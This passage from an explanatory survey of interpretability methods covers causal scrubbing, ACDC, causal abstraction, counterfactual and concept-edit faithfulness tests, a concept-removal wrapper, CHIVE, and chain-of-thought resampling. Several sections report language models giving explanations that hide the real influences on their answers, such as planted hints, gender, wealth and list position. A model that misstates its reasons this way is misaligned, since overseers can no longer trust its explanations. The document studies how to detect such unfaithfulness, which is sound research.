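Under the hypothesis, any node of *G* without a counterpart in *I* is irrelevant. The researchers may redraw *G* as long as the new graph gives the same result on every input in the dataset. For example, they can split a head's output into the part they can predict and a remainder, then claim that only the first part matters.

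Suppose a network receives two numbers from 1 to 4 and outputs whether their sum is even. Node *a* receives the first number, node *b* receives the second, and a final node combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that *a* detects only whether the first number is even, *b* does the same for the second, and the final node checks whether the two results match.

### The algorithm

The tester works backwards from the output:

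1. Pick a reference input from the dataset and keep its right answer for computing the loss.
2. Look at each node that feeds into the current one. If it has a partner in *I*, draw another input at random from those that have the same value of the partner's feature as the reference. This becomes the new reference for that node. Repeat this step from there until reaching the input.
3. If a node has no partner, take its activation on a completely random input. Irrelevant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
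4. Compute the output from these activations, and record the loss.
5. Do this for many reference inputs and average the loss.

If the reference is (3, 2), the correct output is "odd". Node *a* needs an input whose first number is odd, such as (1, 4), and *b* needs one whose second number is even, such as (2, 4). The final node therefore combines *a*'s activation for 1 with *b*'s activation for 4. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs "odd", even though it never processed the reference input.

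When one node feeds into several others, each of those nodes gets its own copy of the first, computed from a different input. Redwood's researchers call this treeifying the graph, because every path from input to output becomes a separate branch.

All replacement values come from real inputs. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the posts, that this fits the claim under test. Researchers who call a part irrelevant usually mean that it carries no useful information about the current input, not that the network would work just as well if the part always output zero.

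### The fraction of loss recovered

The score compares the scrubbed network with the original one and with a baseline in which the tester shuffles the right answers among the inputs:

loss recovered = 100% × (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)

Suppose the task in the example has a quirk that the researchers missed. A 4 in the first position counts as odd, and the network has learned this perfectly. If we use the error rate as the loss, the original loss is 0%, and shuffling the answers raises it to 50%.

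When the first number is 1 or 3, the tester replaces it with 1 or 3, and the answer stays right. When it is 2 or 4, the tester replaces it with 2 or 4, and the answer is wrong half the time because the network treats 2 and 4 differently. The scrubbed loss is therefore 25%, and the hypothesis recovers (50 − 25) ÷ (50 − 0), or 50%. If the tester scrubs only *b*, the score is 100%, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong about *a*. In fact, *a* detects whether the first number is 2.

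The score can be above 100% if scrubbing happens to improve the network's performance, and below 0% if scrubbing hurts performance more than shuffling the answers does, so it isn't really a fraction, despite its name.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classified 99.99% of the strings in the test correctly.

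Based on earlier work, the researchers believed the network ran two checks. The count check tests whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon check scans the string from the right and tests whether opening parentheses ever outnumber closing ones. They thought that one head in the second layer and one in the third did the count check, while the other head in the third layer did the horizon check.

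This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when the researchers added that the two count heads also check whether the first parenthesis is an opening one. Specifying where the count heads get their information then reduced the score to 88%. The researchers also claimed that the horizon head combines a separate check from every position in the string, which gave 77%. Correcting their description of how an early head spreads its attention raised this to 84%. The full hypothesis, with both sets of details, recovered 72%. One run of its test can mix activations from as many as 51 different strings.

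These percentages are misleadingly high. The shuffled loss was 4.30, and the full hypothesis's loss was 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of about 0.57. That program recovers 87% by the same formula. One of the researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison.

The network is very confident, and confident mistakes raise this kind of loss sharply, so both the shuffled and the scrubbed losses were high. The full hypothesis did beat the trivial program on accuracy. The scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. So the hypothesis captured part of how the network works, but 72% is a poor measure of how much.

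### Induction heads

The second experiment used a small language model with two layers of attention heads. Some heads in the second layer are induction heads, which help the model repeat sequences from earlier in the text. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head at the second "urs" attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs" and makes the model more likely to predict "ley" next.

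An attention head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. It then copies a value from the positions that match best. In the standard account of induction, a first-layer head records the previous token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. The induction head builds its keys from this record, while its queries and values depend only on the token at their own position.

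*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on text where induction tends to help. It used a different baseline, running only the induction heads on an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The score is the share of this 0.053 increase that a hypothesis recovers. The standard account recovered 35%, for a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised it four times. The table shows the loss recovered when they scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately and then all together.

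| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First revision: all first-layer heads also pass on nearby tokens, in fixed proportions | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Second revision: queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Third revision: four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
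| Fourth revision: the second, with three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The second revision takes into account that a match on both "D" and "urs" is better evidence of a repeat than a match on "urs" alone. The third had the highest score, but it explains little about what the four heads do. Three of them attend mainly to earlier copies of the current token, which all contain the same information in the first layer. The researchers therefore preferred the fourth revision, which describes these three heads more exactly and still recovers 86%.

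These hypotheses specify only which paths matter, not features such as "even", so this experiment is closer to an ordinary circuit test than the parentheses experiment is. The researchers also used the score to choose their revisions, so the 86% isn't an independent check. The 35% is more informative because it shows that, even in a tiny model, induction heads rely on more than the standard account includes.

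### Interpreting a low score

If a hypothesis captures everything that matters, none of the swaps it permits should change the average loss. A low score therefore shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing, but doesn't show what it is.

Scrubbing one path at a time helps to locate the problem, but the separate losses may not sum to the loss from scrubbing the paths together. For the standard account of induction, scrubbing the queries, keys and values separately led to losses of 49, 21 and 10 points, a total of 80, while scrubbing them together led to a loss of 65.

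The drop in score can also exaggerate how wrong the hypothesis is. In the parentheses network, the horizon head checks for a failure at any position in the string. The tester fills each position from a different string, which can give 40 chances to introduce a slight sign of imbalance that the hypothesis leaves out, and one may be enough to change the answer. A score of 77% therefore doesn't mean that 23% of the mechanism is missing.

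The method can be too strict as well. It allows a swap only if the two inputs have exactly the same value of the feature. If a node measures brightness, the tester can't replace a brightness of 0.50 with 0.51, even though the difference would hardly affect the network. Redwood Research calls it inconsistent to demand exact equality in the swaps and then accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. The researchers had tried a version that allows approximate swaps, but hadn't settled how it should combine two hypotheses.

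A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored something like 95%. With the scores they got, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were useful or so incomplete that they were worthless. He suggested judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

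### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

A hypothesis can get a perfect score by being too vague. In the parentheses experiment, the claim that the whole network outputs whether the string is balanced scores 100%, because the tester can swap only outputs that are already the same. The claim that everything in the network matters also scores 100%, because it permits no swaps. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether an explanation is complete but hardly tests whether it is sound, since citing parts that have no influence doesn't lower the score.

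The dataset also limits the test. In the example with two numbers, suppose the first number is never 4. "Detects whether it is even" and "detects whether it is 2" then permit the same swaps, so they get the same score. If two features are merely correlated, the wrong one can still score well. This happened with the parentheses, where the explanation scored 88% even though it missed that the count heads were also checking the first parenthesis. If a feature is very specific, the dataset may contain no other input to swap in. For example, few texts have the same first name at three particular positions and the same surname at three others.

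Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a network is meant to add up a list of numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high. The last number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we test the false hypothesis that it is irrelevant. Replacing it at random changes nothing half the time, leaving an error of 2. A quarter of the time the replacement lowers the answer by 2, leaving no error, and a quarter of the time it raises the answer by 2, leaving an error of 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

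Comparing the losses example by example would reveal this, because the loss changes by 2 in half the cases. Redwood's researchers preferred the average because a network may contain random interference that nobody needs to explain, and comparing individual outputs would penalize an explanation for leaving it out. Comparing outputs can also miss two mechanisms that the explanation omits if they cancel each other out.

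In real networks, the researchers worry about parts that work against a useful mechanism, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2. If a hypothesis leaves these parts out, scrubbing disables them and the mechanism looks stronger than it is. This can hide the fact that the hypothesis also leaves out parts that help. Scrubbing can also reduce noise when it samples normally correlated activations from separate inputs, because their errors become independent and partly average out.

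The parentheses experiment produced one such result. The score for the hypothesis about the horizon head rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers split the information at each position into several terms and drew each from a different string. The new hypothesis was more specific, so it should have been harder to satisfy. But mixing the terms had diluted the stray signs of imbalance, and the researchers rejected the improvement as unjustified.

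A false hypothesis can even give the network answers that it can't compute. Suppose the network must either guess an unknown bit or answer "I don't know", which always scores 0. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and answer "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average if both kinds are equally common.

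Now suppose someone claims that the network gives its usual guess in easy rounds and the *correct* answer in hard ones. The tester may then replace a hard round with an easy round in which the network guessed that correct answer. This happens half the time, so the scrubbed network earns 5 points per hard round on average. In easy rounds it earns 0.25, because half of its guesses become "I don't know". Its overall average is about 2.6, ten times the original, because the tester used the right answer to choose the replacement.

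To catch such cases, Redwood Research proposes an adversary who may make the hypothesis more specific wherever this changes the result most. If the result changes a lot, the hypothesis left out something important. For the horizon head, the adversary would require taking all the terms at a position from the same string, which brings the score back to 77%. But the adversary may want to redraw the network in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis, and the researchers had no general way to combine the two versions.

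### The number of paths and ACDC

Causal scrubbing can take a lot of computation because it treats every path separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a path through the heads can either skip a layer or pass through one of its heads, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths. A hypothesis that names only a few heads involves far fewer paths, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

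ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoids this by using a much more restricted kind of hypothesis. It starts with the full network and works backwards from the output, replacing the value at each connection with the value from a contrasting input. If the output barely changes, it keeps the replacement. The connections that still carry their original values form the circuit.

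In causal scrubbing terms, an ACDC hypothesis is a list of the connections that matter. It doesn't specify what they carry, so there are no equivalent values to swap and no need for separate copies along each path. The amount of computation depends on the number of connections, and GPT-2 Small has about 9,500 between heads in different layers. ACDC is still slow for large networks, but testing connections is much more manageable than testing trillions of paths.

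One of ACDC's developers sees the two methods as different stages of a project. ACDC searches for a circuit, and causal scrubbing can then test a more detailed account of it. In the two-number example, ACDC could find that *a* and *b* both feed into the answer, but someone would still have to work out what *a* detects.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, a related approach developed mainly at Stanford, also pairs a network with an understandable graph. The tester swaps in activations that should *change* the output, then checks whether the network's output changes as the graph predicts. For example, if the input is (3, 2) and the tester replaces *a*'s activation with the one it has when the first number is 2, the answer should change from "odd" to "even".

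Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the network's behavior unchanged, and never compares the network's output with that of the understandable graph. Suppose a researcher mistakenly writes that the final node outputs "even" when the two results *differ*. The inputs still fall into the same groups, so the causal scrubbing score stays the same. Causal abstraction would reject this hypothesis because it predicts the wrong answers. A researcher at Redwood thought it might be a good idea to also test swaps that should change the behavior, but worried that these could put the network into an off-distribution state and make a correct explanation fail.

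Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. Suppose *a* stores the number itself, and two later parts read it and subtract one reading from the other. If the tester replaces 3 with 1 in *a*, both parts read 1, and the difference remains zero. Causal scrubbing can give one part a 3 and the other a 1, which shows that *a* carries more than whether the number is even. Causal abstraction would reveal this only if the tester also swapped the later parts individually.

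A third approach, locally consistent abstractions, includes a rule for translating each activation into a feature, and checks every node of the graph as well as the final output. It can therefore reject a hypothesis that predicts the right output but misdescribes an intermediate step. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023) shows that each of the three approaches accepts some hypotheses that another one rejects.

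*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) brings several of these tests into one mathematical theory. It treats causal scrubbing as a form of ablation, alongside concept erasure and tests of circuits. This makes the methods' assumptions easier to compare, but a tester still has to decide which swaps should leave the model's behavior unchanged if a particular explanation is correct.

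### Later use

Shlegeris later called causal scrubbing a solid contribution, mainly because of its negative results. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after the posts appeared, partly because of the low scores. He doubted that anyone had ever explained a realistic model in a way that was both very faithful and understandable to people, and he no longer thought it important to measure how faithful such explanations were.

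He also suggested that few others had adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were, so researchers have little incentive to use it. Another researcher replied that people had used it on small models with some success. An explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) had held up well, and two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles.

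Other researchers have since developed tests for the soundness problem. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies formal statistical tests to published circuits, including one for whether a circuit contains connections it doesn't need. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they reproduced the model's behavior. Causal scrubbing would not have penalized those extra connections.

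## Testing a model's stated reasons by editing the question

Anyone who can question a model can test its stated reasons by editing the question, asking again, and comparing the change in the answer with the reasons the model gave. Unlike causal scrubbing and other tests of internal parts, this doesn't require access to the model's activations, which many companies don't give their customers. It works well for explanations in ordinary language, since these usually refer to facts in the question and not to attention heads.

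### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add words to the input instead of removing them. If the added words change the model's answer, the explanation of the new answer should mention them. This is a removal test for completeness in reverse, because deleting the added words would restore the original answer.

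In one example, a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second mentions "a tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the tester inserts "blue" before "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. But the model now explains that a man is not a tall person and doesn't mention the color.

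To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a second model to write insertions that change the answer. They tested explanations from several versions of T5-base, a small Google language model. Using both methods, they found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of the sentence pairs and up to 59% of the inputs in a set of common-sense questions.

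Atanasova and colleagues stress that these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. The tester tries many insertions on each input and needs only one failure, so trying more of them can raise the percentage. Each failure also concerns the explanation of the edited input and leaves the explanation of the original answer untested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses the test, points out that the test gives no information about the explanation if the answer doesn't change.

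An inserted word may also affect the model indirectly, by making it rely on a different part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway. That seems right for a test of completeness, though an explanation that cites only the other part may still be sound.

Atanasova and colleagues also test whether the stated reasons are sufficient, by building a new input from the explanation alone. One model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second sentence follows from the first, so its stated reason wasn't enough to produce its original answer. This test needs explanations with a predictable form, and they couldn't build it for one of their three datasets.

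### Correlating mentions with effects

A model can pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since the repetition always includes the inserted word. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) point this out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and also object that the test only registers changes in the top answer. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not.

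Their version measures how far all the probabilities move, using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of |probability before − probability after|

If the probabilities of three answers go from 80%, 15% and 5% to 30%, 15% and 55%, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the question no longer helps, because a model can score well only by mentioning influential words more often than other words.

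The two tests can disagree about which explanations are more faithful. When Meta's Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations left out 29% of the words that changed its answer on the sentence pairs and 24% on a set of common-sense questions. By that measure, the common-sense explanations were slightly more faithful. But the correlation was 0.41 for the sentence pairs and only 0.08 for the common-sense questions. The common-sense explanations tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they often mentioned the inserted word whether or not it affected the answer.

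The correlational test still inserts only single adjectives and adverbs. It counts a synonym as an omission and gives credit for any mention of the inserted word, even in an explanation that makes no sense.

*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler version of this test on 62 models. Larger models consistently scored higher. Training a model to follow instructions had no clear benefit, and many of the differences came from the length of the explanations. Longer explanations mention more of the words that matter and more of those that don't, so it is better to report the two rates separately than to combine them in one score.

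A tester can also ask the model to edit the text just enough to change its own answer, then check whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that telling models to pick out the evidence before editing made their edits smaller and more like human ones, but less faithful.

### Causal concept faithfulness

People who read an explanation usually want to know about something broader than one adjective, such as whether a candidate's gender mattered. Matton and colleagues therefore edit concepts. For each concept in a question, they measure:

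- CE, the causal effect, which is the distance between the model's answers to the original question and its answers after the concept changes, averaged over the possible changes. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
- EE, the explanation-implied effect, which is the share of the model's explanations that credit the concept with influencing the answer. They count explanations of both the original and the edited questions.

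The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. It is high if the explanations credit the most influential concepts most often. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

In the nurse question, candidate A is 54, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B is 26, enjoys helping people and has excellent problem-solving skills. The table shows GPT-3.5's answers in 100 trials of each version.

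| Version | Chose A | Chose B | Credited traits or skills | Credited age | Credited gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is a man, B is a woman | 26% | 74% | 85% | 62% | 0% |
| A is a woman, B is a man | 70% | 30% | 83% | 72% | 0% |

Swapping the genders moved 44 percentage points of probability from one candidate to the other, so the total variation distance is 0.44, while EE for gender is zero. The stated reasons changed along with the answer. After the swap, one explanation for choosing A cited the experience a 54-year-old is likely to have.

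Averaged over the two versions, the model chose B 52% of the time. The ages and skills it kept citing therefore made almost no net difference, although their individual effects may have canceled out. To find out, the tester would have to edit each one separately.

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and collected 50 responses to each version. The scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that they give little support for this ranking.

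In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. In its explanations, GPT-4o always attributed its answer to what the men were doing, which had a CE of 0.03, and never to their wealth, which had a CE of 0.64.

Removing the men's wealth and swapping it revealed different influences on the models' answers, so a tester who used only one kind of edit would have missed one of them. All three models almost always answered the original question with "undetermined". When the tester removed the mention of wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, so that mention had been part of the reason they declined to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Swapping the men's wealth made GPT-3.5 more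 than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one.

The same question shows why a single score isn't enough. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never credited wealth, which had a CE of 0.28. It scored well because its explanations always credited what the men were doing, the concept with the largest effect. Claude scored 0.45 even though all three concepts had the same negligible CE of 0.03, which left hardly any difference in influence for its explanations to reflect.

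### The removal wrapper

Luo and colleagues use these ideas to change the answer instead of grading the explanation. Their removal wrapper needs a helper model in addition to the model that answers the question:

1. Concept identification: the helper lists the concepts in the question.
2. Explanation attribution: the main model answers and explains, and the helper decides which concepts the explanation credits.
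3. Concept removal: the helper rewrites the question without the concepts that got no credit, keeping everything else.
4. Response regeneration: the main model answers the shorter question in a new conversation, where it can't see the original question or its first answer. The wrapper returns this second answer and its explanation.

For the nurse question, the helper would delete the genders, and the model would have to choose between two people using only their ages, traits and skills.

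Luo and colleagues first tested the wrapper on multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that the user likes a particular option. They used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and kept only questions where the hint had changed the model's answer to the suggested option. With the wrapper, the correlation between CE and EE rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.475 for Qwen and 0.574 for Gemma.

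Much of this increase follows from the design. Each question has two concepts, the factual question and the hint, and the correlation pools them over all questions. When the wrapper deletes a hint that got no credit, the hint's CE and EE both fall to about zero. That shows the deletion worked, but the model hasn't become better at explaining itself.

A less direct measure also improved. Luo and colleagues asked another model to predict the main model's answer to a related question, with and without seeing its explanation:

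gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain rose from −0.083 to 0.211 for Qwen and from −0.190 to 0.125 for Gemma, so explanations that had been misleading became somewhat useful. The uncertainty ranges for the improved figures extend down to zero.

### Why the perfect hint score is automatic

The wrapper also scored a perfect 1 on hint verbalization, which measures how often the explanation credits the hint when the hint has changed the answer. Without the wrapper, Qwen scored 0.225 and Gemma 0.120. Luo and colleagues prove that the wrapper's design guarantees the perfect score. If an explanation doesn't credit the hint, the wrapper deletes the hint and gives the model the plain question. With its randomness switched off, the model then gives the same answer as it would have without a hint, so the case isn't counted.

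Suppose a hint changes a model's answer to 100 questions, and the model credits the hint in 20 of its explanations, for a score of 20%. If a wrapper then restores the original answer in the other 80 cases, the hint changes only the 20 answers whose explanations credit it. The score rises to 100%, even though the model initially wrote the same 100 explanations, 80 of which left out the hint.

The wrapper therefore makes a new answer fit the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation was faithful to the first answer. A tester could check this by comparing the two answers. If they differ consistently over repeated samples, something the explanation left out was influencing the first answer. If they agree, the explanation may be complete, or the concepts it left out may be redundant with those that remain.

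The wrapper has no effect on unsound explanations either. If an explanation cites a concept as an influence when it had none, the concept stays in the question. The guarantee also requires the second explanation to cite the same concepts as the first. If it cites fewer, a concept that remains in the question can again influence the answer without being cited.

### Results on social-bias questions

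The results were weaker on 100 social-bias questions with no planted hints. The table gives the correlation between CE and EE, and the number of hidden concepts, which are those that influence the model's answers much more than its explanations indicate. The combined method also has the model split each question into parts and answer each part without seeing the rest.

| Model | Correlation before | With wrapper | With combined method | Hidden concepts before | With wrapper |
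|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 19 | 10 |

The uncertainty ranges for the correlations overlap for every model. The wrapper roughly halved the number of hidden concepts in two models but not in Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations were less consistent. If a model credits a concept in a share EE of its explanations, two randomly chosen explanations disagree about it with probability 2 × EE × (1 − EE). This probability averaged 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and 7.7% and 6.2% for the other two models. The wrapper therefore deleted different concepts on different runs of Qwen3.5-9B, and the varying questions produced new hidden influences.

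### Edits that change more than intended

All of these methods assume that an edit changes only one concept, which is often hard to achieve in ordinary language. The phrase "a gay man" states both a sexual orientation and a gender, so deleting it removes both. An edit can also change whom the answer options refer to. In the bake sale question, the options are "the rich man" and "the low-income man", so swapping the men's wealth changes which option refers to the man asking for help. Luo and colleagues avoided this by renaming the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" throughout.

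An edit can also make the question strange. In one example, a person at a charity dinner has been a leading donor for years. Changing the dinner to a restaurant opening makes the donations puzzling. If the model then changes its answer, the cause might be the confusion rather than the new setting.

Correlated concepts cause the opposite problem, in which the edit removes too little. One medical exam question describes a patient as anorexic, and all three models always cited this in their explanations as a reason for their answers. Deleting the word barely changed the answers, but this doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful. The edited question still says that she refuses meals and denies being underweight, so a model can work out the diagnosis anyway. The tester would have to remove all of these clues together. Replacing a concept is safer here than deleting it, because the new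 text gives the model a different value to use.

Another model usually writes the edits and judges the explanations, and it makes mistakes. In a hand check of 50 edited questions from each of Matton and colleagues' two datasets, 6% of the social-bias edits and 10% of the medical ones had errors. Luo and colleagues use Qwen3.5-27B both to run the wrapper and to measure its success. If Qwen overlooks a concept in the question, the wrapper leaves that concept in place, and the measurement may not detect the concept's influence. A different model or a person should do at least some of the checking.

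### CHIVE

Planted hints and questions about stereotypes cover only a small part of what models do. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which looks for unexpected behavior in responses to mostly real user prompts and tests possible causes:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts.
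2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag surprising behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question for measuring how often the behavior occurs.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, sampling new responses each time and measuring the change.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave 9 as the top of the range. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake, since the surrounding code made no difference.

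Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate from about 87% to 17%, a drop of 70 points, and renaming only "min" reduced it to 7%, a drop of 80 points. Renaming both reduced it by about 83 points, much less than the sum of the separate drops. As in the min system, the mistake depends heavily on both causes being present.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They keep a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They also filter out vague causes, edits that change several factors, and results that another agent can't reproduce. A false claim doesn't prove that the edited factor had no influence,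 because other factors may be redundant with it.

They then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict these results. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims about Gemma from the conversation alone and scored 0.814 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding any one of three tools, including sparse autoencoders and a method that describes activations in words, did not improve its score, which ranged from 0.808 to 0.812. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited factor and the behavior, but the descriptions in words almost never stated that one caused the other.

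The models' own explanations did no better. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did, and gave the explanations to five other models that had to judge the claims. The explanations helped none of them. After training on CHIVE's findings, the Qwen models wrote more specific explanations. These helped the weakest judges but misled the strongest, because many of the details were wrong.

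Training worked better when the models only had to say whether an edit would change their behavior. They improved substantially, even on planted hints, which weren't in the training data. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same records, it predicted the original models' behavior just as well, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from special access to their own workings.

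CHIVE also found unfaithful reasons in a chain of thought. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two for a short story. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

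## Removing a step of written reasoning and resampling the rest

Moving *Phineas and Ferb* down the list didn't show whether the reason Qwen3-8B wrote, the show's popularity, affected its pick. The written reason could have had an effect, because each sentence in a language model's chain of thought becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterward. To find out what a sentence does, the tester has to remove it and leave the question unchanged.

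### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues ran influential early tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one, the tester stops the model partway through its reasoning and makes it answer immediately. If the answer is the same as after the full reasoning, it apparently didn't depend on the remaining steps. In another, the tester inserts a mistake into a step and lets the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using that step, or it may have corrected the mistake.

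A test that stops the model early and asks for its answer can miss a very important step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, and the other four digits take four binary digits each. Counting four for every digit gives 20, the obvious but wrong answer. In its 13th sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal, which led it to 19 almost 30 sentences later. If a tester demands an answer right after sentence 13, the model hasn't done the conversion yet and gets it wrong, so the sentence looks useless even though it changed the course of the solution.

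Stopping the reasoning early is a better way to find text that comes too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely the model was to give each possible answer if stopped after each step. The model often settled on its final answer in a single step, well before it stopped reasoning, and later steps didn't change that answer's probability. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss in performance.

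Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, made the inserted-mistake test stricter. They gave small Qwen models chains of two to six lookups among made-up words, so they could work out in advance which wrong answer a wrong step should produce. Editing the text of a step produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases with Qwen3-4B. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that step with those from a run in which the step named a different word. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random place.

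They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model depends on its written steps. Part of the gap may come from the replacement method, which succeeded in only 83% of cases even when they applied it to the original fact in the question. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to depend less on its written steps as the task got harder, since its success rate under the activation test fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

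### Resampling from one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning instead of interrupting it. To test a sentence, they keep everything before it and have the model write on from there 100 times. They then do the same with the sentence left in place, and compare the two sets of final answers:

importance of *S* = *D*[ *p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

*S* is the original sentence and *T* is the one that the model writes in its place. *A* is the final answer when *S* stays, *A*′ is the final answer when *T* replaces it, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Matton and colleagues also used:

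*D*[ *p* ‖ *q* ] = the sum, over all answers, of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the model answers correctly in 90% of continuations that keep the sentence but in only 30% of those that start with a different idea. The divergence is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

The condition *T* ≉ *S* is there because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. If it did so four times out of five in this example, the right answer would come up in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the new continuations. The divergence would be only 0.06, and the sentence would look unimportant because most of the continuations would still contain a near-copy of it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore discard the near-copies. They use another model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning,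 and they count two sentences as different if the similarity between their lists is below the median in the data.

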